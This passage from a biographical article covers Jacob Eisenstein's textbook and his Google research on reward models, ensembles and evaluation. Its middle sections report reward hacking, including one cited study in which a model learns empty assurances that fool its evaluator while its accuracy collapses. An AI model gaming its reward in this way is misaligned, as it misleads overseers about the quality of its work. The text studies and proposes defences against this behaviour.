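In October 2018, while Eisenstein was revising the book, Google researchers released BERT, a language model that helped make it standard to train a model on a large body of text (pretraining) and then train it further on a specific task (fine-tuning). He added a few notes on BERT, but in most of the book he assumes that researchers will train a separate model for each task from labelled examples. Only one of the 19 chapters is about language models. The transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and most later language models, appears in a section on translation that he marks as optional.

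In 2021 Eisenstein wrote that pretraining and prompting (giving a model its task in words) seemed to require rethinking the underlying structure of his textbook. He thought any revision should come out of classroom teaching, but by then he had left Georgia Tech for Google.

Some teachers still use the book. Riedl's *Natural Language Processing (CS 7650)* (2026) lists the free draft as the only textbook for the summer 2026 version of Georgia Tech's course. The assignments cover neural networks, classification, language modelling and learning word meanings from context, all of which have chapters in the book. None of the named assignments is on grammatical parsing or formal logic, which take up much of the middle of the book. Li's *Introduction to Natural Language Processing* lists both Eisenstein's book and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook for fall 2026 at the University of Pittsburgh.

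Courses at other universities give Eisenstein's textbook a smaller role or none. USC INK Lab's *Required Readings* for a spring 2026 course at the University of Southern California lists Jurafsky and Martin as the main textbook and Eisenstein as optional, for an overview of machine learning approaches. Bunescu (2026) uses only Jurafsky and Martin in *ITCS 4101* at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. These few courses can't show how widely teachers use either book. Jurafsky and Martin do have the advantage of being able to revise theirs online, and they released a new draft in January 2026. Eisenstein chose conventional publication partly so he could finish the book and move on.

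## Work at Google and Google DeepMind

Eisenstein joined Google in July 2019, shortly before his textbook came out. DBLP lists his affiliation as Google Research in Seattle, but the revised version of a 2023 paper on reward models lists Google DeepMind, as do his papers from March 2025 onwards. Both are research groups within Google, so he did not change employers. His Google Research profile was still online in August 2026.

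On that profile he names language variation and change as one of his main interests, and some of his Google work follows directly from the Twitter research. Developers often score translations and summaries with automatic metrics, some of which compare the output with a text written by a person. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam et al., 2023), Eisenstein and his colleagues tested how leading metrics respond to dialect. Adding dialect features to a sentence often lowered its score more than changing its meaning did. A developer who trusted such a metric could penalize a system for writing correctly in a dialect. As a first step towards fixing this, the researchers added information about regions and languages to a metric's pretraining, which made the metric more robust to dialect and improved its results on a standard benchmark.

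Two other Google projects led more directly to his work on reward models. In 2020 Eisenstein was part of a large group that studied underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well in testing but behave very differently in use. He also worked on MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of BERT that differ in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Researchers can use them to check whether a finding holds for BERT in general or only for one version.

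### Learning from human preferences

A pretrained language model can continue almost any text, but the result may not be what a user wants. To improve it, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually by fine-tuning another language model, to give each response a score that fits these choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response *y*₂ to response *y*₁ for prompt *x* is

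*P* = logistic(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and logistic is the function used in the study of spreading words. If the two scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%; if they are 4 and 1, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Developers can then use the scores in two main ways:

- In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change, but each answer takes *n* times as much writing.
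- In reinforcement learning, the language model changes so that it produces higher-scoring responses. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximize (average reward) − *λ* × KL(*π*, *π*₀). The KL term is the average of log(*π*/*π*₀) over the new model's responses, where *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to a response. A smaller *λ* allows more drift.

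Both methods search for responses with high scores, but a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. The risk grows during reinforcement learning, because the reward model was trained on a fixed set of comparisons and the language model starts to produce responses unlike any in that set. The penalty limits this change, but it also limits real improvements.

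### Combining several reward models

One possible defense is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, first posted in December 2023, examined when this works. Suppose that five reward models score three responses as follows:

| Response | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Median |
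|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | −1 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Long and evasive | 0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Using model 1 alone would select the off-topic response. Using the median score ranks that response last, but it ranks the long response first because all five models score it too highly. The long response would still rank first using the lowest score (1.8 against 0.8). Penalizing differences between the models' scores would not help either, since the scores hardly differ.

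The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how its members come to differ. Gleave and Irving had earlier got poor results from an ensemble and suspected that its members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. To test this, Eisenstein's team pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting values and which pretraining text it sees. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

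The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The reward models for the first two were trained on human preferences, and those for the third were trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Each ensemble combined five reward models that differed either in pretraining ("pretrain ensembles") or only in fine-tuning ("fine-tune ensembles").

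The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. One model could score two responses at 1 and 0, and another could score them at 101 and 100, and both would predict the same preferences. A median across such models would be meaningless, so the team added a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The researchers evaluated the results with other models instead of people. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data. Since it might share the smaller models' errors, they also used Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, to compare responses.

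### Why shared errors survive

The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest reward models for Reddit summaries matched human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when given 16 new candidate summaries, two models with the same pretraining scored the same one highest only 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so only 40% of the time.

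Reward models with the same pretraining also seemed to share errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Reinforcement learning made the reward models' scores differ even more, especially when *λ* was small.

As expected, ensembles did better than single models, and different pretraining helped more than different fine-tuning. These are the shares of prompts for which the larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting model, using the largest reward models and averaging the ensemble's scores:

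| Method of selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles significantly higher than the other kind of ensemble on summaries, but its ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

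Reinforcement learning exposed the reward hacking more clearly. For assistants trained with the smallest reward models, the larger reward model gave these average scores:

| *λ* | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble (median) | Pretrain ensemble (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

At *λ* = 0.025 the assistant had more freedom to improve, but it got worse with all three methods. The decline was much smaller with the pretrain ensemble. With the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score kept rising even at *λ* = 0.01. However, PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences can miss some of it.

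Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in the language models' outputs that the ensembles failed to prevent during training. About half of the assistant's replies contained lists after training, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post became about twice as long. News summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer specific claims reduces the chance of error.

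These habits are good evidence that the members of an ensemble can push a language model in the same direction. They are weaker evidence that the responses got worse, since nobody asked people to rate them and a list is sometimes the best answer. The researchers propose that reward models disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong way when a response is very different. An ensemble would then show little disagreement where its scores are least reliable.

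### A more favorable result

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. Each ensemble normally had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

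The two cautious methods prevented reward hacking in best-of-*n* selection, even with up to 12,500 candidates and a quarter of the training preferences deliberately reversed. Taking the mean did not prevent it when those preferences were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

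Ensembles helped in both papers, but the conclusions differ, probably in large part because the two teams measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the large reward model as the standard for good answers. If that model favored long answers and the small models learned this from it, longer answers would count as an improvement. Eisenstein's team used real human preferences and checked for specific habits. They also trained a separate language model to near convergence for each value of *λ*, whereas Coste's team tracked reward and drift during training. Eisenstein's team argues that tracking them this way can understate the reward achievable at a given amount of drift.

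### What later research found

Adding more reward models may not solve the problem if their errors are correlated. Suppose each of *n* models has errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two models have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then *v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With *ρ* = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6*v*, but even 100 models only reduce it to about 0.505*v*. Averaging does not cancel an error that all the models make in the same direction.

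Theoretical work supports both halves of Eisenstein's conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements on one carry over to the other, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites his team's finding about shared errors and notes that correlated judges add less information than their number of votes suggests. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) concludes that a model's weight in an ensemble should depend on its correlation with the others as well as its own quality.

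Combining reward models from different developers might reduce the correlation. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one with a flaw such as made-up authority or a missing caveat. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and each scored below 70% in at least one category. But their weaknesses differed. On one type of false authority, the best model was right 98% of the time and the worst 34%. A mixed ensemble therefore looks promising, though *HARVE* did not test one, and category averages cannot show how often two models are wrong about the same pair.

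In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a mixed group of evaluators, using ordinary language models instead of trained reward models. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

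Averaging the judgments of four evaluators, three of them from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented it. The averaging result extends Eisenstein's finding to models that differ in much more than their random seeds, but the experiment covered only one kind of task, and one of the four evaluators was the model in training. The 1% result may also be hard to reproduce for open-ended writing, which often has no single correct answer.

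Fu and Xue (2026) proposed an alternative to ensembles in *UMM-RM*. They trained a reward model with several specialized components and then merged the components into one ordinary model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. It generally did better than ensembles of four models, although some reward hacking remained. The models in those ensembles differed only in their random seeds for reward training, so the comparison does not show how the method would perform against a pretrain ensemble.

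### Learning when to search and when to hedge

DBLP lists several papers on reward models that Eisenstein co-wrote in 2024, including ones on combining rewards and on reusing a reward model for another language. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to training. It aims to teach a language model when to answer on its own, when to look something up, and when to express uncertainty. Training examples for this are hard to write because the right choice depends on which questions the particular model can already answer.

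Their solution was a game for three copies of the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. One copy receives a factual question and can query two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search medical abstracts. Each helper returns either a confident answer or a hedged guess, and the first copy gives a final answer. All three copies share a reward for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for each search. The model then trains on the most successful games.

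The reward doesn't directly encourage honesty about uncertainty, but a confidently wrong helper may mislead the group. The researchers analyze a simplified version in which the first copy trusts the more confident helper and picks at random if they are equally confident. In one example, searching gives one helper an 80% chance of being right and the other a 30% chance, guessing gives either of them a 25% chance, and each helper's reward falls by 0.1 if it searches. If the better-placed helper searches, the other expects a reward of 0.8 from hedging, but only 0.45 from searching and answering confidently. It therefore does best to hedge, which makes its confidence informative.

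The researchers then tested the trained model on its own. With access to Wikipedia, it searched for 48% of the questions in a set about relatively obscure topics, down from over 99% before training. Its score for matching the correct answers fell only slightly, from .338 to .321. When it had only the medical abstracts for the same questions, training raised its score from .112 to .235, largely because it stopped relying on irrelevant search results. But it sometimes searched too little. On another set of questions that Wikipedia could answer, it scored .434, compared with .521 for the untrained model.

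A further experiment supports the researchers' explanation. When they told the first copy which helper had sent each answer, it could learn which helpers were reliable without relying on expressions of confidence. The trained model's confidence then became a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one language model, on short factual questions with known answers. Having known answers let them avoid a learned reward model and its errors, but the method would be harder to apply to tasks where nobody can easily check the result.

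### Better use of rewards and evaluations

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference in 2025, adapts a language model's training to how developers will use the model. Developers often train a model as if it will write one response, then have it write several and keep the one with the highest automatic score, or reward (best-of-*n* selection). The method first replaces each response's reward with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, then adjusts this number for the intended use. For best-of-*n* selection, a model that occasionally writes an excellent response may be more useful than one that is consistently good. For safety, consistency matters more, because an attacker can keep trying until one response is harmful. The method improved win rates by up to 3–8% in these settings, and the first step also reduced reward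 hacking.

In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) consider how to measure a model's average quality on a limited budget. Human ratings are expensive and automatic ones can be biased, but combining them can help. Suppose an automatic rater gives 10,000 responses an average of 0.80. On a separate sample of 100 responses, it averages 0.78 and human raters average 0.70. Subtracting this difference of 0.08 from 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.72, which corrects for the automatic rater's bias while using the large sample.

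The new method extends this to several automatic raters with different costs. It uses the correlations between their scores to decide which raters to use, how often, and how much weight to give each. With a small budget it relies mainly on cheap raters, and with a larger one it adds better, more expensive ones. It gave more accurate estimates than existing methods in three tests. Unlike an ensemble of reward models, it can correct an error that all the automatic raters share, if it has some trusted ratings to compare them with. But it corrects an average, so a language model can still exploit errors in the scores of individual responses.

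Eisenstein's papers, which are joint work, are the main guide to his position on AI risk. They deal with specific failures such as reward hacking and misplaced confidence. *Helping or Herding?* recommends research on uncertainty measures that account for how far a response is from the preference data, so that agreement between reward models would count for less on unfamiliar responses.
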